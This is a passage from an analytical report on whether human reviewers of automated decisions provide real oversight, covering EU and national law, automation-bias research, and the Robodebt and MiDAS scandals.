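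The court required Uber to prove that its review was real, and a written procedure was not enough. The electrician's bank also has a written procedure, but only one reviewer, while Uber had two. To defend itself before the Amsterdam court, the bank would need to show what its employee adds to the score, for instance how often he approves a loan against the system's advice or calls an applicant about an odd figure. If he has never done either, the bank would have no better proof than Uber had.

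An interview is a less reliable sign of meaningful human involvement than the court's decision suggests. A bank could have staff phone every applicant for two minutes, read out a script and refuse them all, while a reviewer can study a complete file properly without calling anyone. The court asked only whether human intervention was plausible, and the interview was the evidence Uber happened to have.

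In the Ola case, the disputed outputs included a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver. Privacy International, a campaign group, says that such scores were used in automated decisions about work and pay. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court held that Ola had wrongly rejected the drivers' requests and owed them enough information to understand or challenge the decisions. The drivers benefited because the court treated these decisions as automated. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to such information to solely automated decisions, when the Austrian authority had applied it more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company owes less explanation if it has a convincing human reviewer, which gives companies another reason to appoint one.

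Companies that skip the human reviewer run a larger risk. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending or closing drivers' accounts automatically. The French regulator's announcement, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disagrees and plans to appeal, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says it has never automated permanent deactivations and that low ratings led to only 126 of them in Europe in 2021, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*.

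The fine is more useful to the bank as an indication of what breaching Article 22 can cost than as a precedent on nominal review, because the authority found no reviewers whose work it could assess. A French human rights association filed the complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case took six years, which is too long for an electrician who needs a van this spring.

### Newer definitions of involvement

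Courts decide after the event whether involvement was real. Regulators and legislatures have tried to give companies more guidance beforehand.

The AP's tool, published for consultation in March 2025, covers the people, technology, process and governance of human intervention. Its questions include whether reviewers may consider circumstances that the algorithm ignores, and whether they can correct or add to its data. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot decide what is relevant. One of its examples is an empty address field, which an algorithm might treat as suspicious even though the person has a protected address. The electrician's bad year is similar, because the number is correct but doesn't show the reason for it.

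The tool also treats workload, timing and the order in which reviewers see data as things an organisation has to design, so it addresses the bank's quota more directly than Article 26 of the AI Act does. But the AP does not offer a checklist, and it warns against assuming that more human discretion is always better. People have their own biases, and an applicant may find extra questions intrusive. A reviewer may also doubt his own judgement when the machine produces a precise number, as in the AP's example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership, then sees that an algorithm has scored the candidate 9. The tool sets no minimum time, so the bank could answer all of the AP's questions and still keep its quota of 500 files a day.

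In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Meaningful involvement would be hard to show if refusals followed a credit score nearly every time. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already advised in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser without a new Act.

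At the same time, the UK made full automation easier. Unless a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, a company can now automate it on most of the usual legal grounds if it informs the person affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank therefore gains less by pretending that an employee decides. It would still gain something, because those safeguards don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

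California's privacy regulations define human involvement most concretely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The regulations apply to significant decisions, including lending, and businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules would help the electrician more if she were applying for a flat than for a bank loan.

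California followed this on 30 September 2026 with a law on dismissals by AI alone. How much it helps workers will depend on what a manager has to do for a dismissal not to count as made by AI alone. If signing is enough, employers will have managers sign and do nothing more.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own revision in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The revision would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this abandons the present prohibition with limited exceptions.

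The proposal has not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported the next day that talks would start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. For now, the bank is still subject to the text that the CJEU interpreted in SCHUFA.

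EDRi's objection is strong if automation would replace a loan officer who reads the file, but weaker if it would replace an employee with 500 files a day. Suppose the bank openly automated its refusals, and 25 of the 500 applicants each day asked for a person to look again. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would take 500 minutes, or a little over one working day. The bank could give those applicants real reviews for roughly the salary it now pays an employee to click through all 500 files.

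But the other 475 would get no review, and some of them would have good reasons that they didn't know were relevant. The electrician might not think to mention her illness unless somebody asked about the bad year. The change also wouldn't stop the bank from keeping its nominal reviewer to avoid those 25 reviews. Making automation easier reduces the incentive to fake human involvement, but a strict test of involvement is still necessary.

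### Classification by purpose

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what the provider intends it for, and according to draft Commission guidelines, human involvement does not change that. The bank would therefore have the same duties under Article 26 of the AI Act even if its reviewer were good enough to take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 6(3) does let some systems out, even if they serve a purpose on the high-risk list. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, and it must fit at least one of four descriptions. In a bank's loan department, they might look like this:

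- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting uploaded payslips from bank statements.
- Improving work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a loan officer's letter.
- Detecting patterns in earlier decisions, such as one officer refusing far more self-employed people than her colleagues do. The system must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
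- A task that prepares for an assessment, such as translating accounts from another language.

Under the Act, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and in SCHUFA everyone agreed that credit scoring was profiling. The bank's scoring system therefore can't use any of the four exceptions, even if the provider presents it as preparation for an employee's final decision.

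Providers could also try to avoid a high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. The European Commission says in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that such an exclusion is not enough if the provider's presentation or examples promote those uses. It considers instructions, contracts and sales material together. The bank cannot easily exploit a disclaimer either. If it buys a general assistant that is not high-risk and turns it into a credit scorer, it changes the system's intended purpose and can acquire a provider's duties in addition to its own.

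These parts of the guidelines close the obvious loopholes, but they are still a draft, and even a final version would not bind a court. The provider also makes the first assessment of whether Article 6(3) applies. If it decides that the article does apply, it must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to an authority on request. Until an authority asks, bad reasons may go unnoticed outside the company.

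### Tools that only prepare a decision

There is a good case for exempting small tools, because if the law covered every program used at any stage of a decision, most of the compliance work would go to programs that hardly affect the outcome. If the program that sorts payslips were classed as high-risk, the bank would have the Article 26 duties for it too, and would have to pay for them from the same budget as the reviewers who read refusals. Small software companies might also stop selling useful tools to banks, and loan officers would then go back to sorting payslips by hand, which would not help applicants.

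A tool can look minor and still determine the outcome. The bank might buy a program that condenses each loan file to half a page. The provider calls it preparatory because it gives no score or recommendation. Its summary of the electrician's file states last year's income correctly but omits the doctor's letter. The reviewer now spends ten minutes on her case, thinks hard about the half page and refuses her the loan.

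The provider's classification may well be wrong. A summary that omits the only good explanation for a bad year materially influences the decision, and if it also describes her finances as unstable, it is probably profiling. But if the provider says the tool is exempt, the bank might not tell her that it used it. She would then have little reason to suspect that the reviewer never saw her letter.

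Article 22 of the GDPR might help her, because its test is how the bank reached this decision, not what the software was sold to do. The reviewer saw only the summary, so he did not consider all the relevant data. But he had authority and made his own judgement without rushing, so a court could reasonably find that the decision was not solely automated. Her case would be stronger if the bank's system had prevented him from seeing the original file, and weaker if he could have opened the doctor's letter with one click and chose not to.

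## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

Carelessness sometimes explains why a reviewer doesn't open a document that is one click away, such as a doctor's letter. But in experiments, experienced professionals who knew that a system made mistakes still approved many of them. A bank that gives one reviewer 500 files a day can predict some of these wrong approvals before it hires the reviewer.

### Review as a detection task

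Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as watching a radar screen, separates how well a person can recognise a rare event from how readily he raises the alarm. At the bank, the event is a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan, and the alarm is an override. Two rates describe the reviewer's results, the hit rate H and the false-override rate F:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong refusals he overrides}}{\text{all wrong refusals}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{correct refusals he overrides}}{\text{all correct refusals}}$$

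Suppose that 10 of the day's 500 recommended refusals (2%) are wrong, and that the reviewer catches 30% of wrong refusals and overturns 1% of correct ones. He catches 3 and misses 7, so seven people are wrongly refused and receive a letter saying that the bank has considered their application. He also overturns about 5 of the 490 correct refusals, so the bank lends to people it should have refused.

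That makes 12 mistakes a day, compared with 10 without a reviewer. The review may still be worth having, because a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant, while a bad loan mostly hurts the bank. But the bank couldn't justify the review by saying it reduces the number of mistakes.

The theory turns the two rates into a measure of ability, the sensitivity d′, and a measure of reluctance, the criterion c:

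$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. The formulas assume that the signs of error in a file vary along a single scale, and that wrong and correct refusals form two bell curves of equal width on it. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves. If it is zero, the reviewer does no better than chance at telling wrong refusals from correct ones. The criterion is the point on the scale where the reviewer starts to override, and a positive value means he is more inclined to miss an error than to raise a false alarm.

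The bank's reviewer has a d′ of about 1.80, which means he has some ability to recognise a wrong refusal, but his criterion, c, is about 1.43, which means he is very reluctant to act on it. If he lowered his criterion to zero, with no change in ability, he would catch 8 of the 10 wrong refusals. He would also overturn about 90 correct ones every day, which no bank would tolerate.

Telling the reviewer to be as accurate as possible would make him more reluctant to override the system. Since 49 of every 50 recommendations are right, he would make the fewest mistakes by overriding a refusal only when the evidence in the file is more than 49 times as likely with a wrong refusal as with a correct one. With a d′ of 1.80, he would then catch about one wrong refusal a day and overturn a correct one every other day. His daily mistakes would fall from 12 to between 9 and 10, nearly all of them wrong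 refusals. A bank that wants him to protect applicants therefore has to tell him that a wrong refusal is worse than a bad loan, and accept the losses from more bad loans.

The bank can't calculate H from its ordinary files, because it never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. To calculate it, the bank would have to plant known errors.

### More files and rarer errors

The earlier figure of 58 seconds per file was based on eight hours without a break. In seven hours of actual work, he has about 50 seconds per file, or 25 if the volume doubles. The table shows the day's results under different assumptions.

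| Situation | Hit rate | False-override rate | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong refusals let through | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 files, 10 wrong | 30% | 1% | 3 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 files, 20 wrong, same ability | 30% | 1% | 6 | 14 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 files, 20 wrong, d′ falls to 1.2 | 13% | 1% | 2.6 | 17.4 | 9.8 |
| 500 files, 2 wrong, same rates | 30% | 1% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
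| 500 files, 2 wrong, stricter criterion | 14% | 0.2% | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With only 25 seconds per file, the reviewer would probably read less of each one and become worse at recognising errors. If we assume that his d′ falls from 1.80 to 1.2, he catches fewer wrong refusals among 1,000 files than he used to catch among 500. If he worked just as well as before, doubling the volume would double every number.

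If the provider improves the system so that only two refusals a day are wrong, only about one override in nine would be justified at the old rates. If the reviewer's manager looks into the overrides, the reviewer will learn that most of them are mistaken, and he may sensibly become more cautious. Once he overturns only 0.2% of correct refusals, he catches just 14% of the wrong ones, or one every three or four days, although he is as able as before. Fewer applicants suffer in total, but the reviewer is less likely to notice each wrong refusal.

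### Automation bias

The calculation treats the hit rate as given. One reason it may be low is that reviewers see the system's answer before forming their own.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

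These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same people would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The high error rate may not reassure the bank, because a reviewer whose system is right 98% of the time has less reason to become suspicious than a radiologist who meets a wrong suggestion every few minutes.

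Unlike the mammography figures, a study of knee scans compares clinicians' performance with and without AI. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without it, two weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87% to 96%, and their time per scan fell from 14 seconds to 9.

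In 833 of the 8,000 readings with AI, a correct diagnosis from the system led a clinician who had been wrong alone to the right answer. In 132 readings, a wrong diagnosis misled a clinician who had been right alone, and these made up nearly half of the mistakes clinicians still made with AI. The published proportions imply that, on the scans the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 77% of the time alone and 67% of the time with its help. Wang and colleagues had warned them not to rely completely on the system and had shown them examples of its errors. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

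Experience may protect some reviewers from accepting AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced radiologists called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced radiologists did so in 63% of readings either way. Each group had only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence against the larger mammography experiment, where experts were misled too.

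The same problem occurs when people use language models for open-ended work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. ChatGPT-4o is an old model by 2026, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends less on the model's quality than most results from that period.

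A reviewer can also trust a system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they could see themselves. A reviewer at the bank could easily make the second mistake. The electrician's score is low because her income fell, but the reviewer may count the low income and the low score as two reasons to refuse her when they are largely the same reason.

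### Rare errors, preferences and lost skill

People also miss things because those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed a far larger share of the objects when only one picture in a hundred contained a target than when half did. Later experiments suggested that much of the effect came from a change in criterion, as in the last row of the table. Volunteers had become quicker to decide that a picture contained no target, but not much worse at recognising one.

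This makes laboratory hit rates a poor guide to performance at work. To study how high prevalence and AI support affect readers, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, selected mammograms so that half came from women with cancer. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, ordinary reading found cancer in about 5 women per 1,000. If a bank tests its reviewer on 20 files and tells him that half contain errors, it will probably measure a higher hit rate than he achieves in his daily work.

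A reviewer's own preferences can affect his decisions even when he has plenty of time. In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, professionals who make hiring and lending decisions were about as willing to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Their own biases still affected their choices when the system was fair.

In the bank example, a biased reviewer can apply one criterion to employees and another to the self-employed. Suppose he recognises wrong refusals equally well in both groups, but overturns 1% of correct refusals for employees and 0.2% for the self-employed. The same calculation as before gives hit rates of 30% and 14%. A wrongly refused self-employed applicant would be about half as likely as a wrongly refused employee to have the decision overturned, and the reviewer's average hit rate would not show this difference.

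Skill is harder to study, because it changes over months. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence, in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced colonoscopy doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI that points out growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the following three months. They may have come to depend on the prompts, but the study had no randomised comparison, and a change in the patients or the season could also explain some of the drop.

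A loan reviewer may be at greater risk than these doctors, who had learned their job without AI. The bank's first reviewer may have spent ten years deciding loans himself, but his successor will have learned the work by confirming the system's recommendations and may never have developed the skill the review relies on.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that reviewers are effective if and only if they meet the four conditions that the EDPS borrowed for its list. Each of the failures above leaves at least one of them unmet.

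The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives him only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and so does an override that a manager routinely reverses. The experiments don't test this condition, because the participants' answers always counted. When the reviewer at the bank lacks causal power, the fault usually lies with whoever designed the process.

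Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. A reviewer loses it if he no longer has the skill to read a tradesman's accounts, or doesn't realise that the score already reflects the low income he is looking at. Automation bias is mostly a loss of epistemic access too. Wang's clinicians could see the scan, but they didn't know that the system was leading them away from a correct answer.

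Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Rare errors weaken self-control in this way, and a quota can weaken it too. The bank's reviewer could not choose to read all 500 files properly, even though he could do so for any one of them.

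Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, meaning that he must want to reduce the risk in question. A reviewer who knowingly lets his dislike of lending to the self-employed affect his decisions doesn't meet this condition. If he is unaware of his bias, his intentions may be fine, and he lacks knowledge instead. A conscientious reviewer whose only aim is to make few mistakes also has the wrong intention, since he would let nine in ten wrongful refusals go through.

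According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. On this account, the bank cannot make its employee morally responsible for the seven wrongful refusals just by having him click "confirm". He would also need the time and information to recognise that they were wrong. *Don't blame me (2026)* reports that, in an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

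The scheme's weakness is that its conditions are thresholds, while reviewers' ability to detect wrong outputs is a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues require a reviewer to have "sufficient" knowledge, meaning enough to achieve his objectives, but they don't specify what share of wrong outputs he must catch. The bank would first have to state how many wrongful refusals it is prepared to let through, and few banks will want to put that number in writing.

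### Remedies at the desk

Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion is the obvious way to stop it from influencing that opinion. Sánchez favours this order of work for doctors, but as part of a conceptual framework, not as a tested method. The knee study partly supports it, because clinicians did better alone on scans that the AI got wrong. They did much worse alone over all the scans, however, so judging first would help only if they could tell when to stick to their first opinion.

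Every file in the bank reviewer's queue is a recommended refusal, so he knows the system's answer even if the score is hidden. The bank would have to mix in applications that the system recommends approving, and give him more than 50 seconds per file so that he can form an opinion that goes beyond the word "refuse".

Explanations of AI outputs have a mixed record of helping reviewers catch errors. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a clinical trial published in JAMA in 2023, tested models that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray they had relied on. It involved 457 clinicians, according to Michigan Engineering, where some of the researchers work. Systematically biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the highlighted images did not reduce the harm.

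Written reasoning did better in an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without help or with advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats. Radiologists who received a step-by-step explanation were right 12 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7 points more often than those who received a bare diagnosis. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly help. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

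Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this very well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, and those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it produced step-by-step explanations, in 80% of cases against 75%. In cases where its answers were equally accurate in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. A bank could reasonably buy software that gives reasons, but it shouldn't expect its reviewer to catch more errors because of them.

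General warnings about automation bias seem to offer weak protection. The AI Act calls for reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but Wang's clinicians had in effect been told about it, the Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, and some in both groups still followed wrong outputs. Neither study included a comparable group without a warning, so neither shows that warnings are useless. But they do show that a bank can't treat a training certificate as proof that its reviewer will reject a wrong score.

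Warnings about a particular case are more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to work through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating the reliability of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the study is still a preprint. The trial tested both signals together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic-light ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians may have shifted some of their trust from one model to several.

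A related remedy is to withhold the output when it is likely to mislead. In their 8,000 readings, Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would have cut automation bias by 42%, though they calculated this by combining existing answers, not from a new test. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. A credit-scoring system could similarly give no score to applicants with irregular incomes if the provider knows that its scores for them are unreliable. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still not hand the case to a person, unless someone has built in an explicit mechanism for doing so.

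Limits on workload have the least direct experimental support of these remedies, though the argument for them hardly needs an experiment, because a reviewer can't weigh a doctor's letter he has no time to open. A limit of 60 files a day would give him seven minutes for each. He would still see only about one wrong refusal a day, so he would have time to find it, but the limit would do little to change his expectation that there is nothing to find. More time also doesn't guarantee more care, and the clinicians in the knee study were both faster and more accurate with AI.

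If two reviewers work independently, each catches 30% of wrong refusals, and either can override, together they catch 51%, or about 5 of the 10. They also overturn nearly 10 correct refusals. If both see the same score first, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds much less. Hiding the score but showing the second reviewer the first one's verdict might not help. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

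Better working conditions may affect reviewers' motivation as well as their attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)*, which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make reviewers more likely to want to do it well. That is plausible for someone who now clicks "confirm" 500 times a day, but it is a design proposal and not yet evidence that reviewers would catch more errors.

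### Where people and systems do better together

The best results for AI assistance come from narrow tasks in which a person can check the output quickly. In the Swedish screening trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Screen-reading work fell by 44%, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no worse. Anyone thinking of paying for a second reviewer therefore has a strong reason to test other ways of spending the money.

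When an AI fails to flag a problem, reviewers can become more likely to miss it too. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Similarly, if a bank's software marks some files as "needs attention", the reviewer will probably pay less attention to the others.

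In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people working with AI systems did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The experiments predate the strongest current models, which will outperform people in more tasks. Ben Green uses results like these to criticise policies that rely on human oversight without evidence that people can provide it.

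The bank still has a reason to keep its reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when they had information the AI lacked, even though the AI's predictions did not improve their performance. The doctor's letter is that kind of information. Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to a person or to the AI, and few to a person with AI assistance, unless people can learn to combine their judgement with the AI's properly.

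Suppose 40 of the 500 recommended refusals come with a letter or an explanation that the scoring system can't use. If the reviewer checked only those, he could spend ten minutes on each and finish within his seven hours. He would read the electrician's letter and have a realistic chance of knowing something the system doesn't. But the other 460 refusals would then be solely automated decisions, and the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for them.

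## How organisations remove review from their own decisions

A manager, not the bank's reviewer, decided that he would get 500 files a day. Managers also decide what his screen shows, how much trouble an override causes him and what happens to a file he never opens. Any of these choices can end real review while the bank's policy still states that an employee makes every refusal.

Organisations remove review most visibly by having too few staff and setting tight time targets. Penalties for disagreeing are harder to see. If confirming a refusal takes one click, but overriding it takes a memo and a talk with the supervisor, a reviewer with 58 seconds will seldom override. Default settings can also replace review, for example if the software refuses every application still open at five o'clock. Management can also drop a step altogether, such as phoning applicants whose income has suddenly fallen.

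Most of these choices look like ordinary budgeting and do not become public. Inquiries, courts and journalists have exposed a few in enough detail to show what review the people affected were promised, who changed it and why, what happened to those people, and who was held responsible.

### Robodebt

Many Australian welfare benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared reported incomes with tax records and picked out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated the scheme that replaced this process. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

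Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, which would have taken its officers 43 years at the old rate. The expected savings depended on handling most cases online, and the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. The EDPS describes staff who formally had to validate the debt notices, but the department intended the online version to run from start to finish without them in most cases.

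The system took a person's income for a period, often a whole year, and spread it evenly across the fortnights instead of asking employers for details. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

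Officials told cabinet ministers in a March 2015 proposal that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The proposal did not mention averaging. Yet lawyers in another department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and an official there called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The scheme was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

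Much of the harm came from the system's default. If a person didn't respond to the department's letter, the system averaged her income and raised a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have known that most debts would arise by default. They also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

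Employees who noticed the errors had little power to correct them. A whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims but introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid. Senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved.

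*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on compensation, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One woman lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The inquiry knew of several people who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

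Individual review eventually exposed the illegality. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaged income could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The department stopped only in November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court.

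The government then refunded the money and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved a second, which adds A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than the package was supposed to save.

Holding individuals to account took much longer. In *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and the other had misled Social Services officials as they prepared the cabinet submission, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the member of parliament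 Kate Chaney. The commission referred neither for criminal charges. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission cleared Scott Morrison, the former minister who had approved the scheme's development, and blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

Both corruption findings concern lying to other officials. Removing the check on hundreds of thousands of debts was not in itself corrupt, so an official who had done it openly would have been unlikely to face a corruption finding from that commission. According to SBS, a separate inquiry into breaches of the public service's code of conduct found that employees felt unable to raise risks under an intimidating leadership, and that some senior officials gave junior staff more work than they could do and then deflected accountability.

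### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Fraud requires an intention to mislead, which is hard to judge without considering the claimant's side. A claimant could therefore expect a chance to explain herself and a person to consider her explanation.

When a claimant's records didn't match her employer's, the software sent her a questionnaire, which she had ten days to answer. The questionnaire often went to an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she didn't answer in time, the software recorded fraud by default. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 owed $10,000. Around the time the software launched, the agency cut roughly a third of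 its staff.

The state later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015, and Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. The software had made 40,195 findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part.

The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the employees helped. But an agency that gets 44% of its fraud findings wrong with human involvement can hardly call that involvement a safeguard. The figure also suggests that restoring human review is not enough if the reviewer has the same incomplete records and too little time.

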